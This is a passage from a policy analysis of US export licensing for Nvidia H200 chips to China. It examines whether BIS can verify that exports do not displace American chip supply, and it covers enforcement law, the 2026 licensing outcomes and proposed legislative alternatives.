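Under the European Union's Chips Act, which took effect in September 2023, the European Commission normally monitors supply mainly through voluntary answers. If the Council, which represents the member states, declares a crisis stage, the Commission can require companies to report their production capabilities, capacity and current disruptions. It can fine a company up to €300,000 for false, incomplete or late answers, and add daily penalties. The Council did not declare a crisis even in late 2025, when a dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia threatened European car production.

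The act also appears to respond to the 2021 request. If a non-EU government asks a company established in the EU for information about its chip business, the company must tell the Commission in time for the Commission to request similar information. The data would be of limited use for the H200, because none of its main manufacturing steps takes place in Europe.

The most relevant companies are under Taiwan's jurisdiction. Its Statistics Act requires businesses to answer official surveys truthfully, and the economy ministry collects monthly production figures from factories. The act also forbids the government to use a company's answers for anything except statistics, so officials could not simply forward TSMC's return to BIS. Taiwan also licenses exports of strategic goods, but that system, like end-use checks, concerns destinations and users.

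South Korea can intervene more directly in a shortage. Under a 2022 law on strategic high-tech industries, the industry ministry can order emergency supply measures for up to six months, including changes to companies' production plans. To do that, it would almost certainly need to know what Samsung and SK Hynix were making. South Korea also classifies advanced DRAM processes as national core technology and restricts their transfer abroad. That restriction probably doesn't cover order volumes, but it might cover detailed yield data.

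Neither Taiwan nor South Korea has announced an arrangement to give BIS order-level data. Both have an interest in protecting their manufacturers' reputation for discretion, and South Korea also sells a lot of memory chips to China. An agreement to confirm a few facts, such as the date TSMC started a batch of wafers, would be easier to reach than one to share order books.

The table lists the main questions in a capacity review and BIS's power to obtain each answer. Even with complete records, reviewers might not be certain what a factory would otherwise have made.

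| Question | Record that would answer it | Who holds it | Can BIS compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many H200s have American users received? | Shipments by end user | Nvidia; server makers | Yes; condition (i) requires the count |
| Have American deliveries slipped? | Orders with promised and actual delivery dates | Nvidia | Yes, before approval or by licence condition |
| What was the normal lead time before the Chinese order? | Dated quotations for each product | Nvidia | Yes |
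| Did the exported chips come from stock? | Stock counts and wafer start dates | Nvidia; TSMC | Yes, from Nvidia |
| Did Nvidia give up Blackwells or other chips? | Changes to wafer orders and production plans | Nvidia | Yes |
| Did another American designer receive fewer wafers? | Wafers requested, offered and delivered | AMD, Broadcom, Apple and others | Yes, by subpoena or survey |
| Why did TSMC change an allocation? | Internal planning records | TSMC | Uncertain for records kept in Taiwan |
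| What would the memory maker have made instead? | Wafer plans by product | Micron | Yes |
| The same, for Korean memory | Wafer plans by product | SK Hynix, Samsung | Uncertain; South Korea could require it |
| Who lost packaging slots? | Bookings and changes to them | Amkor; TSMC; ASE | Probably from Amkor; uncertain for the others |
| Would the displaced chips have been used in the United States? | Purchase and installation plans | Cloud companies | Yes for American companies, by survey |

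## Why reallocated capacity is hard to trace and prove

Even if BIS obtained every record it can compel, it would still have to link a particular Chinese order to a particular American loss. That is hard because of the way chip companies reserve and share capacity. An exporter can also sometimes satisfy the wording of its certificate while American customers receive fewer chips.

### A wafer slot has no serial number

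Nvidia gives each finished H200 a serial number, and TSMC gives each batch of wafers a lot number. With both, an inspector could trace an exported chip back to the week its wafer entered the plant. The inspector could not trace the chip it displaced, because that chip was never made. Before production starts, a capacity reservation is only a quantity, and Nvidia can divide it among its products as it likes.

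Suppose Nvidia has reserved 10,000 wafers for June and plans to use 9,000 for Blackwells and 1,000 for H200s. In April a Chinese company orders more H200s, and Nvidia moves 1,000 wafers from Blackwells to H200s. In May an American cloud company cancels 1,000 wafers' worth of Blackwells because its data centre is late. Nvidia could claim that the extra H200s used the cancelled customer's wafers, so nobody lost anything. A reviewer could answer that Nvidia moved the wafers a month before the cancellation, and that other American customers were waiting for Blackwells. The wafer orders are consistent with both accounts.

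Courts face a similar problem when a thief mixes stolen money with his own, and they use conventions to decide whose money he spent first. BIS has published no such convention for wafers.

### What the applicant cannot see

If Nvidia buys extra wafers for H200s, its files will not show whether AMD had asked for the same ones. Nvidia can't easily ask AMD, because competitors that exchange production plans risk breaking antitrust law. AMD would know if it received fewer wafers than it wanted, but not who received the rest.

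IAPS thought that BIS could check the no-delay promise only if delayed American customers complained and could link the delay to an export. AMD could prove its shortfall but not its link to an export. IAPS thought the foundry promise was even harder to check, because a foundry has no incentive to report how it allocates capacity.

TSMC could also answer BIS truthfully without helping much. If BIS asked whether the H200 order had deprived another customer of wafers, it could reply that it had honoured all its contracts. AMD's request for more wafers was only a forecast, and TSMC discounts forecasts. BIS would have to ask which requests TSMC had turned down and why. TSMC keeps that information in Taiwan and would probably withhold it, as it and the Korean memory makers withheld customers' names in 2021.

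### Commitments made before the application

SK Hynix had finished negotiating its 2027 HBM volumes by October 2026. Suppose Nvidia's share included 600,000 8-high stacks, enough for either 100,000 H200s or 75,000 B200s, and in June 2027 Nvidia applies to export 100,000 H200s that contain those stacks. A reviewer would find no Chinese order in October 2026, and by June 2027 would find the stacks already assigned to H200s, with no American order depending on them. Between those dates, Nvidia decided to use the stacks for H200s instead of B200s for American customers, perhaps at a planning meeting that produced no contract or purchase order.

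Tang and Tran expected the timing of H200 shipments to depend partly on such long-lead commitments, including packaging bookings. A reviewer who requests records only from the date of the application would miss most of these commitments.

### Losses that leave no late order

The no-delay promise protects only customers who have placed orders. If a start-up gives up on buying Blackwells and rents computing power instead, Nvidia has no delay to record.

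Diversion may hurt companies that rent chips by raising prices. By the end of 2025, the rise in H200 rental prices described above would have added roughly $576,000 a month to the bill of a company renting 1,000 of them around the clock. But prices are poor evidence of diversion. This rise came before BIS loosened its policy on H200 sales to China, so licensed exports cannot have caused it. If prices rose again after a large export, a reviewer would have to separate the export's effect from that of American demand.

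### Certificates that are true on paper

Suppose Nvidia exports 50,000 H200s from its warehouse, then orders 50,000 more from TSMC for Gulf customers it would otherwise have supplied from that stock. Nvidia can truthfully certify that the exported chips took no new capacity. Making the replacements could displace 25,000 B200s, by the wafer ratio used above, but this falls outside condition (ii), which covers only capacity used to make the chips that the licence authorises.

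When a company records an order also matters. A sales team can treat a customer's request as a forecast and enter it as an order only once a delivery slot is available. Every order would then arrive on the promised date, however long the customer had waited before it was recorded.

An exporter can also exploit the undefined phrase "normal lead times". If it treats its latest quotation as normal, no delivery that meets the quotation counts as late, however long the quoted wait. Even a baseline updated only once a quarter would hide most of a delay that built up over a year.

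Companies can adopt any of these practices without lying, and may do so for ordinary commercial reasons. But the law forbids misleading certifications as well as false ones, so an exporter that concealed the replacement order for the Gulf could still be liable.

### What the government would have to prove

The main provision is section 764.2(g) of *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, the part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) export regulations that covers violations. It forbids making a false or misleading certification to BIS, or concealing a material fact, in connection with an export. It does not mention knowledge. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the government could impose civil penalties for export violations without proving knowledge. That case arose under an older export law, but BIS still treats civil liability this way. To fine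 an exporter, BIS would therefore need to prove that the certification was false or misleading, but not that the exporter knew it was.

Prosecutors have a harder task because they must show beyond reasonable doubt that the exporter acted willfully, which broadly means that it knew its conduct was unlawful. An exporter that had adopted a reasonable reading of "diverted" would have a good defence.

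Materiality is easier to establish. Courts generally treat a fact as material if it could have influenced the official's decision, whether or not it did. A two-day error in a quoted lead time might not be material, but a hidden plan to move wafers from Blackwells to H200s almost certainly would be, because the applicant cannot get case-by-case review without the supply certification.

The penalties are large enough to matter even to Nvidia. The Export Control Reform Act allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a $252 million penalty, which it described as the statutory maximum, against Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment. For 100,000 H200s at the reported Chinese price of $27,000 each, the maximum would be about $5.4 billion.

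A criminal conviction carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, and the Defense Department can suspend its right to government contracts. A false statement voids the licence from the day BIS issued it, so BIS could treat every shipment under it as an unlicensed export.

The government generally has five years from the violation to bring either kind of case. In 2024 Congress extended the limit to ten years for sanctions violations, but not for violations of the Export Control Reform Act. Five years is not long for a capacity case. If an exporter signed a certificate in January 2027 and shipped chips until the end of 2030, BIS would have about a year after the last shipment to bring a case that the original certificate was false. BIS could argue that later breaches started new five-year periods.

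BIS brings cases over false documents. In 2010 it charged a man with two violations, one for his part in submitting a certificate that contained false and misleading information (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Manoj Bhayana, Respondent; Final Decision and Order* (2011)). BIS's report on fiscal year 2025 lists a man who received six months of home confinement and a $4,000 fine for filing false export documents in a stolen-vehicle smuggling scheme. Investigators can compare such a filing with the cargo. The Applied Materials penalty, like the $95 million penalty on the software company Cadence, was for exports to companies on the Entity List. None of these cases required BIS to establish what a factory would otherwise have made.

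### Whether a forecast can be false

The foundry promise is a statement about the future, so it is not false merely because events turn out differently. But it can be false on the day of signing if it misstates what the signer believes or intends. In *United States v. Shah* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a government contractor who had certified that he would not disclose his bid prices to competitors, holding that a promise can be a false statement if the person making it has no intention of keeping it.

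Suppose Nvidia certifies in February that its H200 order will divert no capacity, but a planning memo from the previous week records its decision to move 1,500 wafers from Blackwells to H200s for that order. The certification is false when Nvidia signs it, and the memo could be enough to prove both that the certification was false and that Nvidia knew it. This is the easiest kind of capacity case, and BIS could bring it using the applicant's own files.

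Suppose Nvidia's plans show enough wafers for everyone in February, but an earthquake cuts TSMC's output in May. Nvidia continues making H200s, and its American customers receive their Blackwells late. The certification was honest when Nvidia signed it, but it remains in effect under section 764.2(g). An exporter must notify BIS in writing as soon as it has information that would lead a reasonably prudent person to know that a material fact or intention has changed or may change. Nvidia would break that duty if it did not notify BIS. If it also shipped the H200s, it would break its undertaking to hold back exports that cause delay. BIS could then argue that the licence did not cover the shipments, because a licence covers only the transactions described in the application and its supporting documents.

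The duty to report changes therefore fills part of the gap left by paragraph (dd), which does not clearly require a new certificate for each shipment. It works best when the original certificate is specific. If Nvidia had certified a lead time of twelve months, a rise to fourteen would plainly be a change. If it had certified only that supply was sufficient, it could argue that supply was still sufficient at fourteen months.

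The hardest case is when Nvidia buys extra wafers that AMD also wanted. If "diverted" is read broadly, the certification is wrong, and BIS could in principle fine Nvidia without proving that Nvidia knew it was wrong. But BIS would first have to prove, with evidence from AMD and TSMC, that AMD would have received the wafers and made chips for American users. Nvidia could also reply that it gave an honest opinion about a market it could not see. In *Omnicare* (2015), a securities case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong, although it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. A court might apply the same reasoning here. Nvidia would be safer if it told BIS that it had never asked TSMC about other customers, but BIS would then have reason to doubt the certificate.

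### BIS's staff, caseload and budget

Tracing reallocated capacity requires people who can read wafer orders and production plans, and BIS has lost many of its licensing staff. In fiscal year 2024 it had 585 funded positions, according to GAO, including 218 in Export Administration, which handles licence applications, and 247 in Export Enforcement (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025)).

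*AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story in Transport Topics, reports that nearly a fifth of the 218 employees had left by April 2026, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. BIS as a whole had lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19 percent. A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that it aimed to add 100 staff by July.

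The caseload also fell. BIS processed 30,500 applications in 2025, 20 percent below its annual average for 2019 to 2023, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The person who spoke to Bloomberg attributed the drop partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications. Staff losses explain little of the rise in review times since 2023, because the average was already 60 days in 2024, compared with 62 in 2025.

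Decisions also appear to have become more centralised. One current and two former employees said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, was personally screening all applications for fear of making a wrong decision (WXXI News, *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags*, 2026). Bloomberg's sources described a computer system that lets him block any licence. The person familiar with the bureau's operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog. Warren asked BIS in July whether Kessler was reviewing applications himself.

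BIS's budget is growing, but mainly for enforcement. Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) implies that Congress gave the bureau about $191 million for fiscal year 2025. For 2026, BIS asked for $303 million and 830 positions (BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025)) and received $235 million, according to the trade lawyer Olga Torres (2026).

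In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to a House committee, Kessler (2026) reported that enforcement had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal 2026. He said enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and asked for $301 million and 669 positions for 2027. The law firm Sheppard Mullin observed in *More Guards, No Guides* that the request focused almost entirely on enforcement rather than licensing support. Export Administration would get $11.7 million for 38 more engineers and technical experts, who would be the most useful recruits for a capacity review.

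BIS expected the January 2026 rule to add 100 applications a year, about a third of one percent of its 2025 caseload, so the number of applications should not be the main difficulty. A few analysts who knew the chip industry could probably follow Nvidia and AMD full time, but Kessler's testimony did not mention such a team.

### Is the certification enforceable?

Three early critiques questioned whether the rule could be enforced. CNAS called its safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". IAPS predicted that exporters would sign the certifications whether or not they were true, and that BIS would struggle to check their claims, especially under political pressure to approve sales. Chris McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argued that faithful enforcement would probably block most or all exports, because memory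 was too scarce for exporters to certify honestly. He also thought it would be "difficult, if not impossible" for Commerce to prove that any certification was knowingly false.

McGuire is probably right about criminal cases in which another designer's customers bear the loss. He overstates the problem when Nvidia's own American customers bear it, because Nvidia's plans and delivery records could prove what the company knew. His objection also matters less for civil penalties, which don't require proof of knowledge. But falsity is still hard to prove when a foundry or a rival holds the evidence, so his conclusion holds for much of the foundry promise.

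Defenders of the rule can argue that BIS rarely needs to win in court, because it can refuse a licence, attach conditions or revoke a licence without notice. CNAS and IAPS expected only two chips, the H200 and AMD's MI325X, to receive approval, so BIS would deal mainly with two designers that will need licences again and have a lot to lose from a false certificate. BIS treats voluntary disclosure as a reason to reduce a penalty, and deliberately hiding a significant violation as a reason to increase it. ArentFox Schiff, which advises exporters, put "certification risk" in the title of its note on the rule.

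BIS's recent penalties partly support this reply. They rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and the lawyers Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, described enforcement as an area of continuity during a disruptive year. But a few large settlements account for much of the total, so the rise is weak evidence that BIS would pursue a complicated case about wafer allocation.

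The table applies the reply to each obstacle.

| Obstacle | Does liability help? | Does the power to refuse or revoke help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia can reassign its own wafers before production | Yes; its planning files can prove the change | Yes, if BIS asks for the files before approval |
| Nvidia cannot see what a rival lost | Very little | Only if BIS makes the licence depend on evidence from TSMC |
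| Foreign suppliers keep allocations confidential | No; they have not signed the certificate | Partly; they may cooperate to win a customer's licence |
| Nvidia commits parts before it applies | Little, if the certificate is true when signed | Partly; the risk of refusal may deter early orders |
| American buyers pay more or never order | No | Little, because BIS may never learn of the loss |
| Stock, order dates or lead times make the certificate true on paper | Only if the certificate is misleading | Yes; BIS can define the terms in licence conditions |

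BIS's discretion over licences helps with more of these obstacles than penalties do, because BIS can refuse an application when evidence is missing but must supply the evidence itself in a penalty case. CNAS argued that exporters should bear a significant burden of proof. BIS could impose one under the existing rule by refusing to approve new production without a letter from TSMC about the requests TSMC had turned down. TSMC might decline to write the letter, but Nvidia is one of its largest customers and could press it to do so.

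Revocation is a weaker threat when the exporter ships quickly. If Nvidia delivers all 100,000 chips in the first three months of a four-year licence, BIS has no shipments left to stop. IAPS made a similar point about Chinese buyers, which have little reason to fear losing future sales after one very large purchase. BIS could preserve the threat by licensing smaller quantities at a time and checking deliveries to American customers before approving more.

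BIS's strongest sanction, a full ban on Nvidia's exports, is a threat that is hard to believe because it would cut off the allies to which the administration wants to sell American AI. BIS can issue a narrower order, perhaps covering only sales to China, which is a more credible threat.

The reply also depends on officials wanting to use their powers. The reports that Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals suggest otherwise, and CNAS noted that the administration could change the rule or approve exports above the cap whenever it chose. In November 2026 some former Commerce officials alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling (CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*). Smuggling is far easier to prove than diverted capacity, so exporters who believed the allegations would have little reason to fear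 a case about wafers.

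## What happened to the H200 licences in 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licensed nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese buyers in the first half of 2026. Few had reached mainland China by December, largely because Beijing restricted imports, and by then Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 there.

### From the announcement to the first licences

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. He offered the same terms to AMD, Intel and other American companies, as ArentFox Schiff noted. On 19 December Nvidia asked for permission to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated news summary of licensing records that Congress published in November. BIS issued the January rule more than three weeks after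 Nvidia applied, so any certification about American supply must have come after the application.

That request seems inconsistent with Eastland and Ford's report that BIS approved Tencent for all 150,000 chips it asked for. Nvidia may have replaced the first application with smaller ones.

Around the turn of the year, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese companies had ordered far more H200s than Nvidia had in stock and that Nvidia had asked TSMC to make more. If the sources were right, Nvidia approached TSMC before BIS published its condition on foundry capacity.

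The President's 25 percent share became a tariff on eligible chips that enter the United States on their way to China. At the reported Chinese price of $27,000, the tariff could be as much as $6,750 per chip, or less if the importer declares a lower value. The tariff is the same whether Nvidia takes an H200 from its warehouse or makes one from wafers it had planned to use for Blackwells. It may reduce total exports, but it gives Nvidia no reason to sell old stock before making new chips.

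On 15 January, John Moolenaar, the top Republican on the House China committee, raised the supply condition in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that the DRAM shortage was an "immediate challenge" under the new conditions and expected it to limit the number of licences, according to Bloomberg's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). His argument applies only to H200s that Nvidia had not yet made.

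BIS had not approved a sale by 24 February, when David Peters, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China*). BIS issued the first licences in the spring, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

### The March shift to Vera Rubin

In early March DIGITIMES reported that Nvidia had halted production of H200s for China and moved the TSMC capacity to its next-generation Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia had reportedly made about 250,000 H200s by then and could restart in about three months. Later that month Jensen Huang said Nvidia was restarting H200 manufacturing because Chinese orders had arrived.

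The H200 is made on a 5-nanometre process and Rubin on a 3-nanometre one, so the report cannot mean that TSMC simply started Rubin wafers on the H200's lines. Nvidia may have cancelled planned H200 wafers and received more 3-nanometre wafers in return. Those wafers would have come from TSMC's spare output or from another customer, and the freed 5-nanometre slots would have been available for other chips, most obviously Blackwells. TSMC may instead have brought forward the conversion of some 5-nanometre tools, though that probably takes several quarters. The report could also have referred to packaging, but Amkor, rather than TSMC, was reportedly packaging most of the H200s for China.

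The quick reversal favours the first explanation, because Nvidia can change its orders for wafers that TSMC has not yet started, but TSMC could not have converted a line and changed it back within a few weeks.

If the report is right, Nvidia treats the two products as alternatives when it plans how to use its suppliers, which counts against Howell's claim that their supply chains are separate.

The report does not measure displacement, however. Neither Nvidia nor TSMC has published how many wafers moved or how many additional Rubins resulted. Suppose Nvidia gave up 2,500 H200 wafers, enough for 100,000 chips at 40 good dies per wafer, and received 2,500 3-nanometre wafers instead. If Nvidia was already using all the HBM4 it could buy, the new dies would go into storage and it would finish no additional Rubins. If it had spare HBM4 and packaging, it could make tens of thousands more.

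Even a known increase in Rubin production would need careful interpretation, because Nvidia was already preparing to bring Rubin to market in 2026 and might have moved some of the capacity regardless of China's orders. A reviewer would also need to know how many of the additional Rubins went to users in the United States.

Making an H200 from bare silicon takes more than twice as long as the three-month restart time Nvidia gave. Nvidia may have meant the time it needed to finish chips from stored dies, or the time before TSMC could start new wafers. A reviewer would need to know which, because only the second would use new logic wafers.

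### What BIS approved

By May BIS had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, but none had received any. Details became public on 19 November, when Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to release licensing records. The committee described the release as the most detailed disclosure in the act's history in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). A BIS summary dated 11 May listed approvals for 879,868 chips across 21 applications, with the approved licences marked "Approved, not shipped". Companies had requested 3,444,160 chips since December.

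These totals combine Nvidia's and AMD's chips. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* listed approvals of about 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. It listed AMD approvals of about the same size for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, and for the ride-hailing company DiDi. AMD therefore had at least 225,000 of the licensed chips on those figures, which leaves Nvidia with no more than about 655,000. A total of 750,000 H200s, or 75,000 for each of ten buyers, is therefore too high for the licences BIS had issued by 11 May.

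The repeated figure of 75,000 looks like a limit for each buyer from each supplier. James understood the limit to be 100,000 chips per company. The released records are better evidence than press reports on this point, although BIS could have raised the limit after May. Nvidia said only that BIS had approved "limited volumes".

BIS continued to approve buyers during the summer. Forkast, relaying a Reuters story of 14 July, reported that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and the server maker Maginfra had permission to buy H200s. On the same day, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal". He said shipments had begun, but there had been "very few" (Shepardson and Freifeld, for Reuters).

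### Beijing's restrictions and the chips in Hong Kong

China's government appears to have been the main obstacle by then. The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that in July Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models. The total might be fewer than 200,000, and officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). In August Nvidia told American investors in a securities filing that China had restricted some H200 sales (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026)).

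ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Under the terms James described, they had to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, most of the chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the power to run them.

In early November, two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. A third said that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in recent months (CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Demand in China still appeared strong. One person put the price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China at more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times the price a year earlier.

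The Hong Kong figure is difficult to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth about $16 billion. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, enough for about 89,000 chips at that price. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* pointed out that the $2.4 billion covers all licensed products in Nvidia's Hopper generation, so it may include more than H200s. Nvidia may not yet have recorded the stored chips as sales if it still controlled them. The sources may also have included chips that reached Hong Kong by other routes, or overestimated the number.

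Ownership would not affect the 50 percent cap. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so licensed chips stored there should count as exports even if no mainland company can use them.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). She gave no reason, and nobody at Nvidia has publicly linked the halt to a shortage of chips for American customers.

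The table separates the stages that press reports often run together.

| Stage | Reported figure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3,444,160 Nvidia and AMD chips | BIS summary released by Congress |
| Licensed by 11 May | 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips; no more than about 655,000 from Nvidia | The same summary; the split is an estimate from Mathur's list |
| Made | About 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and about 250,000 more by early March | Press reports; Nvidia has not confirmed either figure |
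| Shipped by mid-July | "Very few" H200s | Kessler's testimony |
| Sold in the quarter to 25 October | $2.4 billion of Hopper products | Nvidia's earnings call |
| Stored in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 H200s | Two unnamed people |
| Delivered to mainland companies | About 10,000 H200s each for several companies | One unnamed person |

If the production figures are right, Nvidia had about 950,000 H200s by early March, at most a week or two after BIS confirmed that it had approved no sales. That was more than enough to fill every Nvidia licence on the May list. BIS's decisions could therefore have affected only the capacity that Nvidia used after the March restart, and nobody has published a reliable figure for that production.

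### What is known about the capacity condition

BIS does not appear to have published a finding on manufacturing capacity for any H200 application, or to have described what evidence of adequate American supply it accepted. After the November release, Commerce said that its licensing followed the January rule, which imposed "significant additional national security-related requirements". BIS told CNBC that several agencies had taken part in the decisions and that Congress had received information about denials too. In those statements, neither Commerce nor BIS mentioned requesting production data, setting a licence condition on capacity or refusing a licence because supply was tight.

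Congress and the press mostly discussed the buyers. Mast called Maginfra and another company named in Nvidia's applications suspected "smuggling fronts". According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), the committee said the risk of diversion was rated "low" in every Nvidia and AMD application. "Diversion" here almost certainly means end-use diversion, so the rating is not evidence that anyone considered whether the orders took capacity from American customers.

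BIS approved about one in four of the chips requested. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, took this as a sign that officials were not approving everything. He is right that BIS cut the quantity, but its reason could have been tight supply, the 50 percent cap, concern about China's computing power or a simple limit on each buyer.

The approvals best fit a limit on each buyer. Nvidia and AMD had different stocks, suppliers and American backlogs, so a review of their capacity would be unlikely to produce the same figure, 75,000, for both. But BIS could have considered capacity when it chose that figure.

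AMD's approvals are harder to explain. Under the sales estimates that CNAS used, the cap would have let AMD export only about 31,000 MI325Xs, yet BIS appears to have licensed at least 225,000 AMD chips. CNAS may have greatly underestimated AMD's American sales, or some buyers may have obtained licences for chips they never expected to receive. BIS may also have intended the cap to apply to exports instead of licences, since condition (iii) limits the number of chips exported. If BIS applied the cap when it approved licences, it may have pooled the two companies' allowances, since the approved total is close to the combined limit of about 881,000 chips implied by CNAS's estimates. AMD's count of its American shipments, which condition (i) requires, would help to decide between these explanations.

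BIS may have examined capacity without publishing a finding. Licence files are confidential, and Nvidia said its approvals carried "strict conditions" without listing them. BIS could have asked for wafer dates and stock records, found that Nvidia would fill the licences from existing stock, and approved the applications on that basis, with no obligation to announce it.

The approvals also do not establish that the exports displaced no American supply. BIS could have accepted a signed certificate without checking it, as IAPS predicted, or postponed the question because the exporter can file the certificate after approval. The low number of deliveries is not evidence that the condition worked, because China's import restrictions would have kept the number low even if BIS had ignored American supply.

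Congress could settle some of these questions by asking for the supply certifications and the data that came with them. The Senate Banking Committee has scheduled an interview with Lutnick for 17 December, and Gregory Meeks, due to become chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January, also plans to question him (*Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers*, The Korea Times, 2026).

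## Other ways to protect domestic supply

To apply the January 2026 supply conditions, BIS has to estimate what factories would have made if it had refused the licence. Other rules would need different evidence, and some would need much less. Congress has considered two such rules, and BIS could write several others itself.

These measures can be compared using one hypothetical sale, in which Nvidia applies to export 100,000 H200s to a Chinese company for about $2.7 billion. American users probably lose 50,000 to 75,000 Blackwell B200s if Nvidia makes the chips for this order, but they lose few or none if the chips come from existing stock.

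### First refusal for American buyers

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, were among the sponsors of the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which would put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. In the Senate text, an exporter of data-centre chips to China or another "country of concern" must certify that:

- it published a notice of the sale, waited at least 15 business days for American buyers to respond, and gave preference to any that asked for some or all of the chips and took material steps to buy them within 15 business days of asking;
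- it has no backlog of American requests for the same chip, or for a comparable one that uses a substantially similar production process or supply;
- it cannot reasonably foresee, from the information it has, that the sale will cause such a backlog or reduce critical production capacity for American buyers in the next 12 months;
- it is not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms.

BIS would have to deny any application without this certification. The House version contains much the same tests.

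For the 100,000 H200s, BIS would need Nvidia's notice, the replies to it and Nvidia's order book. The notice would give BIS direct evidence of American demand for H200s, which it otherwise has to estimate. But a cloud company that has no use for H200s may still want the Blackwells that Nvidia could make with the same memory.

The backlog clause deals with that problem, perhaps too bluntly, by counting any documented request that specifies a quantity, a price and a delivery date. In late 2025, customers had 3.6 million Blackwells on order, so Nvidia could hardly have signed, even for H200s that had sat in a warehouse for a year. To do so, it would have had to argue that all the waiting customers would get their chips within "commercially standard" lead times, a phrase as open to dispute as "normal lead times" in the January rule.

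An exporter could also comply without giving American buyers much of a chance. The Senate text does not require exporters to publish prices, contract terms or delivery schedules, so a notice might be too vague to attract offers. The foresight test depends on what the exporter knows, and Nvidia does not know what AMD has failed to get from TSMC. American buyers could also abuse the rule by requesting chips only to delay a rival's sale, and the bill directs BIS to write rules for requests made in bad faith.

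The Chinese company would wait three to six weeks longer and might then lose the chips. Nvidia would have to announce a sale it would rather keep private.

The Senate included the act in its defence bill for fiscal 2026 and passed the bill on 9 October 2025, according to Mondaq. The House left it out of its own version, as Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* noted, and negotiators dropped it from the final law. Nvidia led the lobbying against it with White House support, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The separate bills went to the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees, neither of which appears to have voted on them. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

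### Review by Congress

The April 2026 Senate text of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would have the government sign the certificate instead of the exporter. BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application and the proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days if it sends them between 10 July and 7 September. BIS would also have to certify, among other things, that the licence will not harm the defence industrial base, including the availability of AI chips and their main components for Americans, and attach the analysis behind its certificate. The bill names high-bandwidth memory, which the January rule does not.

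The original House text, *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), was much stricter. It would have required BIS to certify that there were enough components such as HBM to meet all American demand, which BIS could not honestly have done during the memory shortage of late 2026. The April wording covers only the effect of the licence itself, so BIS would again have to compare production with and without the export.

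For the 100,000 H200s, BIS would therefore still need the same records from Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers, and the certification clause gives it no new power to get them. An administration that wanted the sale could send Congress a superficial analysis, or split the order into ten licences, each too small to have a visible effect on supply.

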